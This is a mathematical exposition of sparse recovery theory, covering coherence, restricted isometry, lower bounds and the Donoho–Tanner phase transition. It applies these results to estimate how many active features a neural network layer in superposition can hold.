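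### What the square-root limit limits

Restoring the eleven replaced columns barely changes μ but greatly changes what the layer can distinguish. Bruckstein and colleagues note that when the entries of W are independent Gaussians, every m columns are linearly independent with probability one. With such a dictionary, exhaustive search in exact arithmetic recovers any 2,048 active features, while the coherence bound guarantees recovery of only five. The square-root limit therefore applies to what one can prove from pairwise overlaps, and a layer may support far more features.

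The loss comes from the proof, which treats every overlap as having size μ and adds up all the interference with the same sign. For 64 active features in the random dictionary, this bounds the interference at 64 × 0.104 ≈ 6.7 times the value of a feature. But most overlaps are much smaller than μ and their signs vary, so for a typical set of 64 features at value 1, the interference has a standard deviation of √(64/4,096) = 0.125.

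One way to exploit this cancellation is to give up the uniform guarantee. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) describes Tropp's result that, for signals drawn from a random model, basis pursuit fails with probability at most 2n·exp(−1/(8μ²k)). The permitted k then grows as 1/μ² divided by a logarithm, which at the Welch bound is of order m/log n rather than √m.

At the size of the example layer, however, the constants cancel the gain. With μ at the Welch value, the bound on the failure probability is about 0.9 per cent for k = 33, and for k = 50 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. With μ = 0.104, the bound exceeds 1 even for a single active feature, which basis pursuit always recovers. A uniform guarantee for k beyond order √m requires a condition on groups of columns, such as restricted isometry, instead of on pairs.

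## Restricted isometry and the k log(n/k) count of measurements

The overlap between two directions gives only indirect information about a sum of many. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candès and Tao, 2004) introduced a condition on whole groups of directions, which limits how much W can change the length of a sparse vector.

### Lengths of sparse combinations

The restricted isometry constant of order k, written δₖ, is the smallest number δ such that

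(1 − δ)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Wx‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖₂²

for every k-sparse x. An isometry preserves all lengths. With fewer dimensions than features, W cannot do that, because it maps some nonzero vectors to zero, but it may nearly preserve the lengths of the sparse ones.

For a set S of k features, let W_S be the m-by-k matrix of their directions. The length ‖W_S v‖₂ ranges from the smallest singular value of W_S to the largest as v varies over all unit vectors. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of W_SᵀW_S, the matrix of inner products between the k directions. So δₖ is the most that any squared singular value differs from 1, across all C(n,k) sets of k features chosen from n.

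For two unit directions with inner product c, the squared singular values are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the restricted isometry constant of order 2, δ₂, equals the coherence μ. For larger groups, coherence gives only the bound δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ. The eleven simplex directions in the previous section attain this bound, since their coherence is 1/10 and δ₁₁ = 1 because they sum to zero. The random dictionary also has a coherence of about 0.10, but a typical group of eleven of its directions has squared singular values between about 0.90 and 1.11, so δ₁₁ shows that the simplex directions are linearly dependent and coherence does not.

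As with exhaustive search, recovery of k-sparse vectors depends on groups of 2k columns:

‖Wx − Wx′‖₂² ≥ (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖x − x′‖₂².

The condition δ₂ₖ < 1 therefore requires every 2k columns to be independent, as before, and also sets a minimum distance between the measurements of two different k-sparse vectors, proportional to the distance between the vectors. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing: How Sharp Is the Restricted Isometry Property*, point out that telling sparse vectors apart requires only the lower inequality. A matrix can stretch some of them a great deal and still keep them distinct.

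### Candès's theorem and the sharp threshold

Candès (2008), in *The Restricted Isometry Property and Its Implications for Compressed Sensing*, proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. The theorem also covers noise and vectors that are only approximately sparse. For noise of length at most ε, let x̂ be the output of the noise-tolerant decoder from the previous section. Then, for every x,

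‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₀‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k + C₁ε,

where xₖ keeps the k largest entries of x and replaces the others with zero. The constants C₀ and C₁ depend only on δ₂ₖ. At δ₂ₖ = 0.2 they are about 4.2 and 8.5.

The first term matters for neural features because they may be weakly active rather than exactly zero. Suppose k = 16 and sixteen features have the value 1, which gives a vector of length 4. If another hundred features have the value 0.01, their magnitudes sum to 1 and the first term is about 4.2 × 1/4 ≈ 1. If all the other 65,520 features in the example layer have the value 0.01, the sum is 655 and the bound is almost 700, which is too large to be useful. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound when a limited number of features are weakly active, but not when all the remaining features are.

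The proof is short when there is no noise and x is exactly k-sparse. Let z = x̂ − x, so that Wz = 0. Since ‖x̂‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁, the total magnitude of the entries of z off the support of x is at most that of the entries on it. Let z⁽⁰⁾ be the part of z on the support. Sort the remaining entries by magnitude and cut them into blocks of k, so that z⁽¹⁾ holds the k largest, z⁽²⁾ the next k, and so on.

No entry in a block exceeds the average magnitude in the block before it, so ‖z⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾‖₂ ≤ ‖z⁽ʲ⁾‖₁/√k. Adding these inequalities gives

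‖z⁽²⁾‖₂ + ‖z⁽³⁾‖₂ + … ≤ (‖z⁽¹⁾‖₁ + ‖z⁽²⁾‖₁ + …)/√k ≤ ‖z⁽⁰⁾‖₁/√k ≤ ‖z⁽⁰⁾‖₂.

So the many small entries cannot outweigh the few on the support.

Restricted isometry also keeps vectors with separate supports nearly perpendicular. If u and v are k-sparse and have no active position in common, then |⟨Wu, Wv⟩| ≤ δ₂ₖ‖u‖₂‖v‖₂. For unit vectors, this inner product is a quarter of the difference between ‖W(u + v)‖₂² and ‖W(u − v)‖₂², and both squares lie between 2(1 − δ₂ₖ) and 2(1 + δ₂ₖ).

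Now let u = z⁽⁰⁾ + z⁽¹⁾. Because Wz = 0, Wu equals −W(z⁽²⁾ + z⁽³⁾ + …). Taking the inner product of both sides with Wu gives

(1 − δ₂ₖ)‖u‖₂² ≤ ‖Wu‖₂² ≤ √2 δ₂ₖ‖u‖₂(‖z⁽²⁾‖₂ + ‖z⁽³⁾‖₂ + …) ≤ √2 δ₂ₖ‖u‖₂².

The factor √2 appears because u consists of two blocks, whose lengths sum to at most √2‖u‖₂. If u were nonzero, δ₂ₖ would be at least 1/(1 + √2) = √2 − 1, contradicting the theorem's assumption. So u = 0, the later blocks are zero too, and x̂ = x. Noise and weak entries each add a term to these inequalities, which gives the error bound its two terms.

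The value √2 − 1 comes from this method of proof. Candès and Tao's first condition used three constants, δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1, according to *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candès, Romberg and Tao, 2006). After 2008, other mathematicians raised the limit on δ₂ₖ to about 0.45 and then 0.47. *A Note on Guaranteed Sparse Recovery via ℓ1-Minimization* lists these improvements and credits Davies and Gribonval with a proof that the limit cannot exceed 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

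Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, closed the gap by proving that δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 suffices, with an error bound of the same form. They write the small entries as a weighted average of sparse vectors instead of cutting them into blocks. More generally, they show that δₜₖ < √((t − 1)/t) is enough for any t ≥ 4/3. This condition is sharp, because for any ε > 0 and large enough k, there are matrices with δₜₖ < √((t − 1)/t) + ε for which basis pursuit fails on some k-sparse vector. These matrices are specially constructed, and another matrix with the same constant may do much better.

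### From one support to all of them

Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing δₖ for a given matrix is NP-hard. For a random matrix, however, we can bound the probability that δₖ is large, and this bound gives the count of k log(n/k) measurements. Let the entries of W be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/m.

Start with a single unit vector v. The entries of Wv are independent with variance 1/m, so ‖Wv‖₂² is an average of m squared standard normal variables and has mean 1. Such averages concentrate tightly:

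P(|‖Wv‖₂² − 1| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−mt²/12) for 0 < t < 1.

*Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (Ayaz and Rauhut, 2018) uses the same inequality for matrices whose entries are ±1/√m with random signs, so the argument does not depend on the Gaussian distribution.

Next, fix a support of size k. There are infinitely many unit vectors on it, but it is enough to check a finite net, chosen so that every unit vector on the support lies within 1/4 of a point in the net. The net needs at most 9ᵏ points, because balls of radius 1/8 around points at least 1/4 apart do not overlap and all fit in a ball of radius 9/8. If the squared length is correct to within δ/2 at every point in the net, it is correct to within δ for every unit vector on the support. The probability of failure on this support is therefore at most 2 · 9ᵏ exp(−mδ²/48).

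The last step covers all C(n,k) supports. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound:

P(failure) ≤ 2 · C(n,k) · 9ᵏ · exp(−mδ²/48).

Since C(n,k) is at most (en/k)ᵏ, this is below η whenever

m ≥ (48/δ²)(k ln(9en/k) + ln(2/η)).

For fixed δ and η, and n much larger than k, the right side is a constant times k log(n/k). Recovery requires restricted isometry of order 2k instead of k, which changes only the constant.

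The logarithm comes from the number of supports. Choosing k features from n is roughly like choosing one from n/k candidates k times, so ln C(n,k) is slightly more than k ln(n/k). The net adds only k ln 9, since a support of size k spans k dimensions. The factor 1/δ² appears because the fluctuations of an average shrink as 1/√m. The constant 48 is an artefact of simple estimates. With this bound, certifying δ₂₄ < 1/√2 for 65,536 features, which is enough to recover twelve active features, would take about 26,000 dimensions.

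Gaussian matrices allow a better calculation because sharp bounds on their singular values are known. For a group of s columns, Ayaz and Rauhut cite the result that the smallest singular value falls below 1 − √(s/m) − r with probability at most exp(−mr²/2). The largest exceeds 1 + √(s/m) + r with at most the same probability. The example layer has about e²¹¹ groups of 24 directions. With r = 0.33, each probability is at most about e⁻²²³ for a single group, so with near certainty the singular values of every group lie between 0.59 and 1.41.

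The squares, 0.35 and 1.98, are not equally far from 1. But multiplying both W and h by the same number does not change what basis pursuit returns, and a suitable factor brings δ₂₄ down to 0.70, just under 1/√2. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every vector with up to twelve active features. Without the rescaling, the argument would guarantee recovery only up to six. Using groups of 3k directions and Cai and Zhang's threshold for t = 3 raises the guarantee to fourteen.

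Coherence certified five active features for the same random dictionary, so the gain at this size is modest, but it grows quickly with k. To certify 64 active features, the layer's average, the coherence argument required about 715,000 dimensions for random directions, whereas the restricted isometry argument requires about 17,000.

The union bound over supports is unnecessary for one given vector. A logarithm with a small constant remains because basis pursuit must still rule out each of the n − k inactive features. Ayaz and Rauhut show that, for large n and k, about 2k ln(3n/η) Gaussian measurements recover a given k-sparse vector with probability at least 1 − η. Their proof, applied to the actual size of the example layer, guarantees recovery of 81 active features with 99 per cent probability. So recovery with a random dictionary probably works for any particular average input, though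 this argument is not a guarantee that one dictionary works for all such inputs at once.

### What the logarithm pays for

A better matrix or decoder cannot remove the logarithm if recovery has to be stable for every input. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, require that the decoder's output x̂ satisfy

‖x̂ − x‖₁ ≤ C‖x − xₖ‖₁

for every x and some fixed C. The decoder must recover k-sparse vectors exactly, and when there are weak entries as well, its total error may be at most C times their total magnitude. Under this requirement, m must be at least a constant times k log(n/k).

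The proof works by packing many separate regions into the activation space. We divide the features into k groups of about n/k each and consider inputs with exactly one active feature, at value 1, in each group. Coding theory gives a large subset Y of these inputs in which any two differ in at least half of the groups, so their ℓ1 distance is at least k. The logarithm of the size of Y is still of order k log(n/k).

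Each y in Y can be combined with any pattern of weak activity z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C). If patterns built this way from two different members y and y′ produced the same activations, the decoder would return the same vector w for both. By the stability requirement, w would be within (1 + C)γk of both y and y′, so y and y′ would be at most k(2 + 2C)/(3 + 2C) apart. This is less than k, which contradicts the choice of Y. The regions of activation space for different members of Y therefore cannot overlap.

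All these regions fit inside the image of the ℓ1 ball of radius (1 + γ)k. That image is a copy of each region scaled up by a factor of (1 + γ)/γ = 4 + 2C, so its volume is (4 + 2C)ᵐ times as great. Y therefore has at most (4 + 2C)ᵐ members, and taking logarithms gives the bound on m. The number of supports determines both the upper and lower estimates of the measurements needed. In the random construction, W must approximately preserve the lengths of vectors on every support, and in the lower bound, the activation space must contain a separate region for each of a large selection of supports.

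Do Ba and colleagues extend the bound to random matrices that need to succeed with probability only 3/4 on each input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stresses that the bound applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power.

Exhaustive search can work with 2k measurements because it only has to distinguish vectors that are exactly k-sparse. With so few measurements, adding a small amount of weak activity to one input can give it the same activations as a very different input.

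Basis pursuit needs the logarithmic factor even without noise or weak features. Suppose it recovers every k-sparse vector, and let Y be a set built as before, but with k/2 active features in each member and distances of at least k/2. The difference y − y′ between two members is k-sparse, so no other vector with the same activations has a smaller sum of magnitudes. The ℓ1 balls of radius just under k/4 around the members of Y therefore have disjoint images. These images all fit inside the image of a ball with three times the radius, so Y has at most 3ᵐ members, and m is again at least of order k log(n/k).

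The k log(n/k) count has exceptions that could matter for neural layers. If feature values cannot be negative, Blanchard and colleagues note, 2k + 1 well-chosen measurements are enough in the noiseless case. Also, the lower bound for stable recovery assumes the least favourable pattern of weak activity. Do Ba and colleagues prove that when the weak values are instead drawn uniformly at random from the ℓ1 ball, a number of measurements proportional to k is enough to identify members of Y with high probability. This is because random weak activity spreads over all n features, so its ordinary length ‖z‖₂ is tiny even when ‖z‖₁ is not. Whether the weak features of a real network resemble random noise is an empirical question.

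The bound also applies only to linear encoding. A nonlinear code can list the k largest values and their positions in just 2k numbers. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) argues that this code is fragile because a small error in a stored position points to a different feature. In a linear code, small errors change the recovered values only slightly. Vompa adds that the nonlinear code's discontinuities would make it hard to learn by gradient descent. These are plausible reasons to expect linear codes in trained networks, but they don't prove that networks use them.

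### How loose the constants are

The lower bound gives a rate of growth but is of little use for a layer of ordinary size. For 64 active features among 65,536, and C = 1, Do Ba and colleagues' explicit formula requires only about 100 dimensions, fewer than the 128 required by the elementary bound m ≥ 2k. With k fixed at 64, the formula exceeds 2k only when there are more than about 330,000 features.

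The sufficient conditions err in the other direction, requiring more measurements than recovery needs. Blanchard and colleagues compared three proofs that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector from Gaussian measurements. Even at the most favourable ratio of m to n, the restricted isometry proof requires m ≥ 317k. Rudelson and Vershynin's proof, based on the geometry of the null space, requires m ≥ 56k, and Donoho's analysis of projected polytopes requires m ≥ 5.9k. All three reach the same conclusion about the same matrices and decoder, so the more than fiftyfold difference between the first and last comes entirely from the method of proof.

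Blanchard and colleagues also checked whether poor estimates of the constants caused the loss. They ran search algorithms for groups of columns that distort lengths unusually strongly, and found distortions at least about half as large as their theoretical bounds. With the observed values in place of the bounds, the recovery condition would allow at most 2.5 times as many active features. Most of the loss therefore occurs in the step from restricted isometry to recovery. They used Foucart and Lai's recovery condition, the best then available, and Cai and Zhang's later threshold removes part of the loss.

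| Guarantee for random directions in the example layer | Vectors covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | all | 5 |
| Restricted isometry, order 2k | all | 12 |
| Restricted isometry, order 3k | all | 14 |
| Ayaz and Rauhut, with probability 99% | one given vector | 81 |
| Exhaustive search in exact arithmetic | all | 2,048 |

Simulations confirm that these conditions are stricter than necessary. In *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009), Maleki and Donoho ran more than 90 million reconstructions to tune several decoders and observed that recovery succeeds over a much larger range of m, n and k than restricted isometry guarantees. For basis pursuit with Gaussian matrices, an exact threshold can replace the constants. Restricted isometry remains useful because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, it applies to many kinds of matrix and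 decoder, and because the same argument that proves exact recovery also bounds the error from noise and weak features.

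## The Donoho–Tanner phase transition

For random directions in the example layer, coherence and restricted isometry guarantee recovery for all inputs at once with at most 14 active features. Neither condition shows where basis pursuit stops working, but that point is known exactly when the entries of W are independent Gaussians. As the layer grows with the undersampling ratio m/n and the sparsity ratio k/m held fixed, the probability that basis pursuit recovers a given k-sparse vector tends to one if k/m is below a critical value and to zero if it is above. The critical value depends only on m/n.

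These critical values form a rising curve when plotted with m/n on the horizontal axis and k/m on the vertical axis. The curve is named after David Donoho and Jared Tanner, who computed and studied it. Basis pursuit almost always succeeds below the curve and almost always fails above it. Mathematicians call this change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing.

The transition is easy to see in simulations. In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) ran basis pursuit with 100 and with 600 features, using 50 random trials for each combination of k and m. For each k, the success rate rose from almost zero to almost one over a narrow range of m.

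### Which faces survive the projection

In the earlier picture, an octahedron was flattened into a hexagon, and basis pursuit succeeded for the edges that became the hexagon's sides. The same picture extends to any number of features. The vectors with ‖y‖₁ ≤ 1 form a solid called the cross-polytope, which has corners at 1 and −1 on each axis. Each choice of k active features and their signs corresponds to a face with k corners, and there are 2ᵏ C(n,k) such faces.

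W maps the cross-polytope to a solid in m dimensions. A face survives if its image is a face of the new solid, and otherwise its image cuts through the interior. Basis pursuit recovers the vectors with a given support and signs exactly when their face survives. As long as W has no accidental dependencies among its columns, Donoho and Tanner therefore obtain

share of supports and signs recovered = (k-corner faces of the image) / 2ᵏ C(n,k).

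For nonnegative features, a simplex replaces the cross-polytope, as the triangle replaced the octahedron in the example. The simplex's image is the convex hull of the feature directions, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

Far more faces survive in high dimensions than in three dimensions, where the segment between two points of a large cloud usually passes through the interior. For 65,536 random points in 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly certain that every point is a corner of the convex hull and every segment between two points runs along the hull's surface.

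Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, start from an exact formula by Affentranger and Schneider. If Q is the original solid, a random projection to m dimensions loses, on average,

2 Σ_ℓ Σ_F Σ_G β(F,G) α(G,Q)

faces, where ℓ takes the values m + 1, m + 3 and so on. F ranges over the faces in question, and G over the ℓ-dimensional faces that contain F. The internal angle β(F,G) is the share of directions around F that lead into G. The external angle α(G,Q) is the share of directions perpendicular to G that are outward normals of Q.

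The number of pairs (F,G) grows exponentially with n, while both angles shrink exponentially. The ratios m/n and k/m alone determine which effect is stronger, and therefore whether the sum is huge or negligible. A threshold occurs where the two exponential rates balance.

### Most supports or every support

There are two thresholds, which differ in how many faces the projection may lose. The weak threshold is the largest k/m at which the projection loses only a negligible share of the faces. Below it, basis pursuit succeeds for nearly every choice of support and signs. The strong threshold is the largest k/m at which the expected number of lost faces tends to zero. Below it, a single random W almost certainly allows recovery for every choice of support and signs, which is a uniform guarantee. Above the strong threshold, the expected number of lost faces grows without bound.

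When m/n is small, Donoho and Tanner show that the weak threshold approaches

m ≈ 2k ln(n/m),

for both signed and nonnegative features. For the strong threshold, the leading factor is 2e ≈ 5.4 instead of 2:

m ≈ 2e k ln(n/(m√π)) for signed features, and
m ≈ 2e k ln(n/(2m√π)) for nonnegative ones.

These formulas contain n/m where the restricted isometry count contained n/k. The difference is minor when m/n is very small, because n/k = (n/m)(m/k) and m/k is only of order ln(n/m) near the threshold. The formulas also hold when n grows much faster than m, as long as ln n remains small compared with m.

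The exact thresholds for the example layer come from solving the equations behind these approximations at m/n = 1/16. The values at m/n = 1/2 come from Donoho and Tanner.

| Threshold | k/m at m/n = 1/2 | k/m at m/n = 1/16 | k in the example layer | k from the small-m/n formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, signed | 0.385 | 0.164 | 673 | 739 |
| Weak, nonnegative | 0.558 | 0.203 | 832 | 739 |
| Strong, signed | 0.089 | 0.043 | 177 | 342 |
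| Strong, nonnegative | 0.134 | 0.052 | 213 | 500 |

The simple weak formula is within about 11 per cent of both exact values. The strong formula gives about twice the true threshold here, because the true threshold approaches it very slowly as m/n falls. This makes it a poor guide for layers with ordinary values of m/n.

Knowing that features are never negative raises the weak threshold by 45 per cent when there are two features per dimension, but by only 24 per cent when there are sixteen. The advantage vanishes as m/n approaches zero.

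Restricted isometry guaranteed recovery of all inputs with up to 14 active features, but with the same matrices and decoder this property holds up to about 177. The 177 comes from a limit theorem, while the 14 is a bound for this exact size. But the exponential rates imply that, in a layer of this size, reducing k by one cuts the expected number of lost faces by a factor of more than a million, so finite-size corrections should move the threshold by only a few features. The layer's average input has 64 active features, well below 177, so with a random dictionary, basis pursuit should recover all inputs of that sparsity.

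Between the two thresholds, failures exist but are very rare. With 300 active signed features, there are about 3 × 10⁹²⁰ choices of support and signs. The same exponential rates put the expected number of failures at about 10⁶⁷⁰, or roughly one choice in 10²⁵⁰, so random testing would almost certainly never find one. Someone who knows W and can choose the active features may be able to construct one, though we can't tell from the count how hard that would be. Donoho and Tanner draw the same distinction for error-correcting codes. The weak threshold applies to errors in random positions, and the strong threshold also covers errors placed by an opponent who knows the code.

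If W is Gaussian, every support of size k has the same probability of success, because permuting the columns of W or reversing their signs does not change its distribution. The weak threshold for "typical" inputs therefore applies to any input chosen independently of W, even if the active features are correlated, as when French text and mentions of Paris always occur together. In a trained network, W is not independent of the inputs, because training adjusts the feature directions to them.

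### A formula for the curve

Counting faces gives the curve but offers little insight into it. Amelunxen and colleagues derive the weak threshold more simply by treating a cone as if it had a dimension.

The descent cone at the true vector x is the set of directions in which one can move a small distance from x without increasing the sum of the magnitudes of its entries. Basis pursuit recovers x if and only if the null space of W contains no nonzero vector in this cone. For a Gaussian W, the null space is a random subspace of dimension n − m.

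Two random subspaces of an n-dimensional space share a line only if their dimensions add up to more than n. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that cones behave almost the same way if we use their statistical dimension, which is the expected squared length of the projection of a standard normal vector onto the cone. For a subspace it equals the ordinary dimension, and for the cone of nonnegative vectors it is n/2. If the descent cone has statistical dimension D, basis pursuit should therefore succeed when D + (n − m) < n, or m > D.

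To calculate D, they use the fact that the squared length of a vector's projection onto a cone equals the vector's squared distance to the polar cone, the set of vectors at an angle of at least 90° to every vector in the original cone. The polar cone of the descent cone at x consists of the vectors whose entries are τ·sign(xᵢ) on the support of x and between −τ and τ elsewhere, for some τ ≥ 0. This is the same pattern as in the dual certificate for basis pursuit, scaled by τ.

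Now take a vector of independent standard normal entries and fix τ. An active feature contributes (g − τ)² or (g + τ)² to the squared distance, depending on its sign, and either has mean 1 + τ². An inactive feature contributes nothing if |g| ≤ τ, and (|g| − τ)² otherwise. With p = k/n, adding these contributions and choosing the best τ gives

m/n = min over τ ≥ 0 of { p(1 + τ²) + (1 − p) E[(|g| − τ)₊²] },

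where (a)₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The right side is slightly larger than D/n because it uses one τ for all draws of the normal vector. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that the resulting error in D is at most 2√(n/k), which is about 20 dimensions near the example layer's threshold, or four active features.

Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero turns the formula into a recipe for drawing the curve, which Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012), in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*, give explicitly. For each τ > 0, one point on the curve is

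m/n = 2φ(τ) / (τ + 2φ(τ) − 2τΦ(−τ)), k/m = 1 − τΦ(−τ)/φ(τ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −τ.

In the example layer, m/n = 1/16 corresponds to τ ≈ 1.937, which gives k/m ≈ 0.1642, or k ≈ 673 active features. The two terms of the minimum divide the layer's 4,096 dimensions between active and inactive features. The active features take up 1 + τ² ≈ 4.75 dimensions each, or 3,196 in total. The 64,863 inactive features take up the other 900, about one seventieth of a dimension each. At the threshold, the layer needs about 6.1 dimensions per active feature.

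When features are nonnegative, the estimate of an inactive feature can only be too high, so (g − τ)₊² replaces (|g| − τ)₊² in the formula. In the recipe, each 2 in the expression for m/n becomes 1, and the expression for k/m stays the same. The solution is then τ ≈ 1.641 and k ≈ 832, or 4.9 dimensions per active feature.

The formula also implies that basis pursuit typically needs about 608 dimensions to recover 64 active signed features among 65,536. The example layer has almost seven times that many. The restricted isometry argument required about 17,000 dimensions, but its guarantee covers all such inputs rather than a typical one.

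*Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2013) gives the same formula a statistical meaning. Suppose an observer sees each feature without interference from the others, but with Gaussian noise of variance one. The observer estimates each value by soft thresholding, which moves the observation towards zero by τ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than τ. For a strongly active feature, the mean squared error is 1 from the noise plus τ² from the shift. For an inactive feature, it is E[(|g| − τ)₊²]. The critical m/n is therefore the mean squared error per feature with the best τ and the least favourable feature values. The paper uses this connection to analyse approximate message passing, an iterative decoder that reaches the same curve with soft thresholding.

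### How sharp the transition is

In a layer of finite size, the success rate falls over a range of k rather than at one value. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that, for any η between 0 and 1, basis pursuit with a Gaussian W succeeds with probability at least 1 − η if

m ≥ D + √(8 ln(4/η)) · √n.

If m is below D by the same margin, the probability of success is at most η. The margin grows only as √n, so relative to n it shrinks as 1/√n.

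For η = 0.01 and 65,536 features, the margin is about 1,772 dimensions. In the example layer, recovery of a given vector therefore succeeds with at least 99 per cent probability if the vector has up to 328 active features, and fails with at least 99 per cent probability if it has about 1,080 or more. Ayaz and Rauhut's result gave the same guarantee of success for up to 81 active features. With 64 active features, the inequality implies that the probability of failure is below one in a billion.

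The actual transition is much narrower than this proof allows. Donoho and Tanner measured it for Gaussian matrices with 200, 400 and 1,600 features, running 1,000 trials at each setting. As a function of k/m, the success rate approximately followed the tail of a normal distribution with a standard deviation close to 0.65/√n. The value of k/m at which half the trials succeeded was about 0.001 to 0.002 above the theoretical curve at 1,600 features, and the gap shrank roughly as 1/n.

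The example layer's m/n of 1/16 is below the range of 0.2 to 0.8 in their tables. If this scaling still holds there, the success rate falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the number of active features rises from about 660 to 686. A layer with four times as many dimensions and features would have a transition half as wide relative to m.

### Other random matrices

Everything so far assumes independent Gaussian entries, whose rotational symmetry makes the geometry tractable. In 2009, Donoho and Tanner tested whether the curve depends on this assumption. They compared the Gaussian case with eight other kinds of random matrix, for both signed and nonnegative features:

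- entries that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and entries with random signs;
- entries equal to −1, 0 or 1, with a third, three fifths or nine tenths of them zero;
- rows drawn at random from a discrete cosine transform, which is a relative of the Fourier transform, or from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are ±1 and whose rows are perpendicular;
- expander matrices, in which every column has ones in the same small fraction of its positions and zeros elsewhere.

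They solved 2,948,000 linear programs in 16,984 different situations, which took 6.8 years of processor time. In each, they drew a sparse vector, computed its measurements and counted a success if the program returned the vector to six digits. At 1,600 features, the curves of 50 per cent success for these matrices were visually indistinguishable from the Gaussian curve. (For the Hadamard matrices the largest size was 512.)

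For each situation, Donoho and Tanner then divided the difference between the Gaussian and non-Gaussian success rates by its standard error. Most of the results were between −2 and 2, as expected if there were no real difference. However, the differences varied slightly but systematically with m/n, so they rejected the hypothesis that success rates agree exactly at finite size. These trends shrank roughly as 1/√n, which is consistent with exact agreement in the limit of large n.

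The largest discrepancies came from very sparse matrices with few rows, where some standardised differences reached 20. Such matrices often have dependent columns, because a column of 20 entries, each zero with probability 0.9, has a 12 per cent chance of containing only zeros. No decoder can recover the feature that corresponds to an all-zero column. At 1,600 features, these matrices no longer stood out.

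The curve describes basis pursuit with random directions, and other matrices can do worse or better. A matrix of ones makes all features indistinguishable. With nonnegative features and no noise, however, 2k + 1 well-chosen measurements are enough, so a suitable dictionary in the example layer could support 2,047 active features instead of 832. The curve is therefore not an upper limit on what a layer can hold.

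Bayati and colleagues first proved this universality. They assume that the entries of W are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The entries need not have the same distribution. Each entry must also include an independent Gaussian component, which can be arbitrarily small. They consider this last condition an artefact of the proof and need it for only one of the two directions. Their proof follows approximate message passing step by step and shows that, in a large system, its behaviour depends only on the means and variances of the entries.

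Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications*, remove the need for a Gaussian component. They require independent entries with mean zero, variance one and a distribution symmetric about zero, plus mild regularity. Most entries can be zero, as long as the proportion of nonzero entries stays fixed as the matrix grows. They prove that the transition occurs at the statistical dimension for all such matrices, up to an error that is small relative to n. The result is therefore informative only when the statistical dimension is an appreciable fraction of n.

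Some of Donoho and Tanner's matrices follow the curve even though neither theorem covers them. The 0-or-1 matrices have a nonzero mean, and the entries within each row of the cosine and Hadamard matrices are not independent. Both theorems also concern only the weak threshold. They do not show that the strong threshold of about 177 carries over to other matrices, since the strong threshold requires recovery on every support and is therefore more sensitive to rare coincidences among the columns. Whether the directions a network learns resemble any of these random matrices is a separate empirical question.

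A different argument covers matrices with strongly dependent entries. Without noise, multiplying both sides of Wy = h by an invertible matrix leaves the solutions unchanged, so basis pursuit returns the same result. *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (Abbara, Baker and colleagues, 2019) applies this to matrices of the form W = UΣV, where U is a rotation, Σ contains the singular values, and V is a uniformly random rotation independent of both. If the singular values are nonzero, U and Σ can be cancelled, leaving m rows of a random rotation. All such matrices therefore share the Gaussian threshold, however uneven their singular values.

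Abbara and colleagues also tested cosine matrices, Hadamard matrices, and matrices made by applying ReLU, the sign function or the hyperbolic tangent to a product of two Gaussian matrices. The last kind resembles the output of a network layer with random weights. In simulations with 2,000 or 4,096 features, ℓ1 recovery matched the Donoho–Tanner curve for all of these matrices.

The same paper extends universality beyond basis pursuit to Bayes-optimal recovery, in which the decoder is given the density p and the distribution of the active values. Message passing that uses this information also has a sharp transition, at a larger k than basis pursuit for the same m and n. Beyond that transition there can be a hard phase, where the activations still determine x but the best known efficient decoder fails to find it. With exact arithmetic, exhaustive search would recover almost every vector in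 this phase.

Earlier proofs showed that the optimal error and the start of the hard phase are the same for matrices with independent entries of mean zero and equal variance as for Gaussian matrices. Abbara and colleagues extend this to the rotated matrices and observe the same transition numerically for cosine and Hadamard matrices. Work on how generally these results hold continues, for example in *Universality of AMP via Tree Pairings* (2025).

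### Noise and weakly active features

With noise, no decoder recovers the values exactly, so the curve no longer separates perfect recovery from failure. For basis pursuit it marks the point at which a standard bound on the error ceases to exist. Take noise of length at most ε and the noise-tolerant decoder, which allows any y with ‖h − Wy‖₂ ≤ ε. The true vector satisfies this constraint, so the sum of magnitudes of the estimate x̂ is no larger than that of x, and x̂ − x is in the descent cone. Both vectors fit h to within ε, so W(x̂ − x) has length at most 2ε. If W shrinks no vector in the cone by more than a factor σ, then

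‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ 2ε/σ.

For Gaussian entries with variance 1/m, an inequality due to Yehoram Gordon shows that σ is at least about 1 − √(D/m) in a large layer. With 64 active features in the example layer, the error is then at most about 3.3ε. With 600 active features, the bound is about 46ε, and it grows without limit as k approaches 673. A layer that must tolerate noise therefore has to operate well below the curve.

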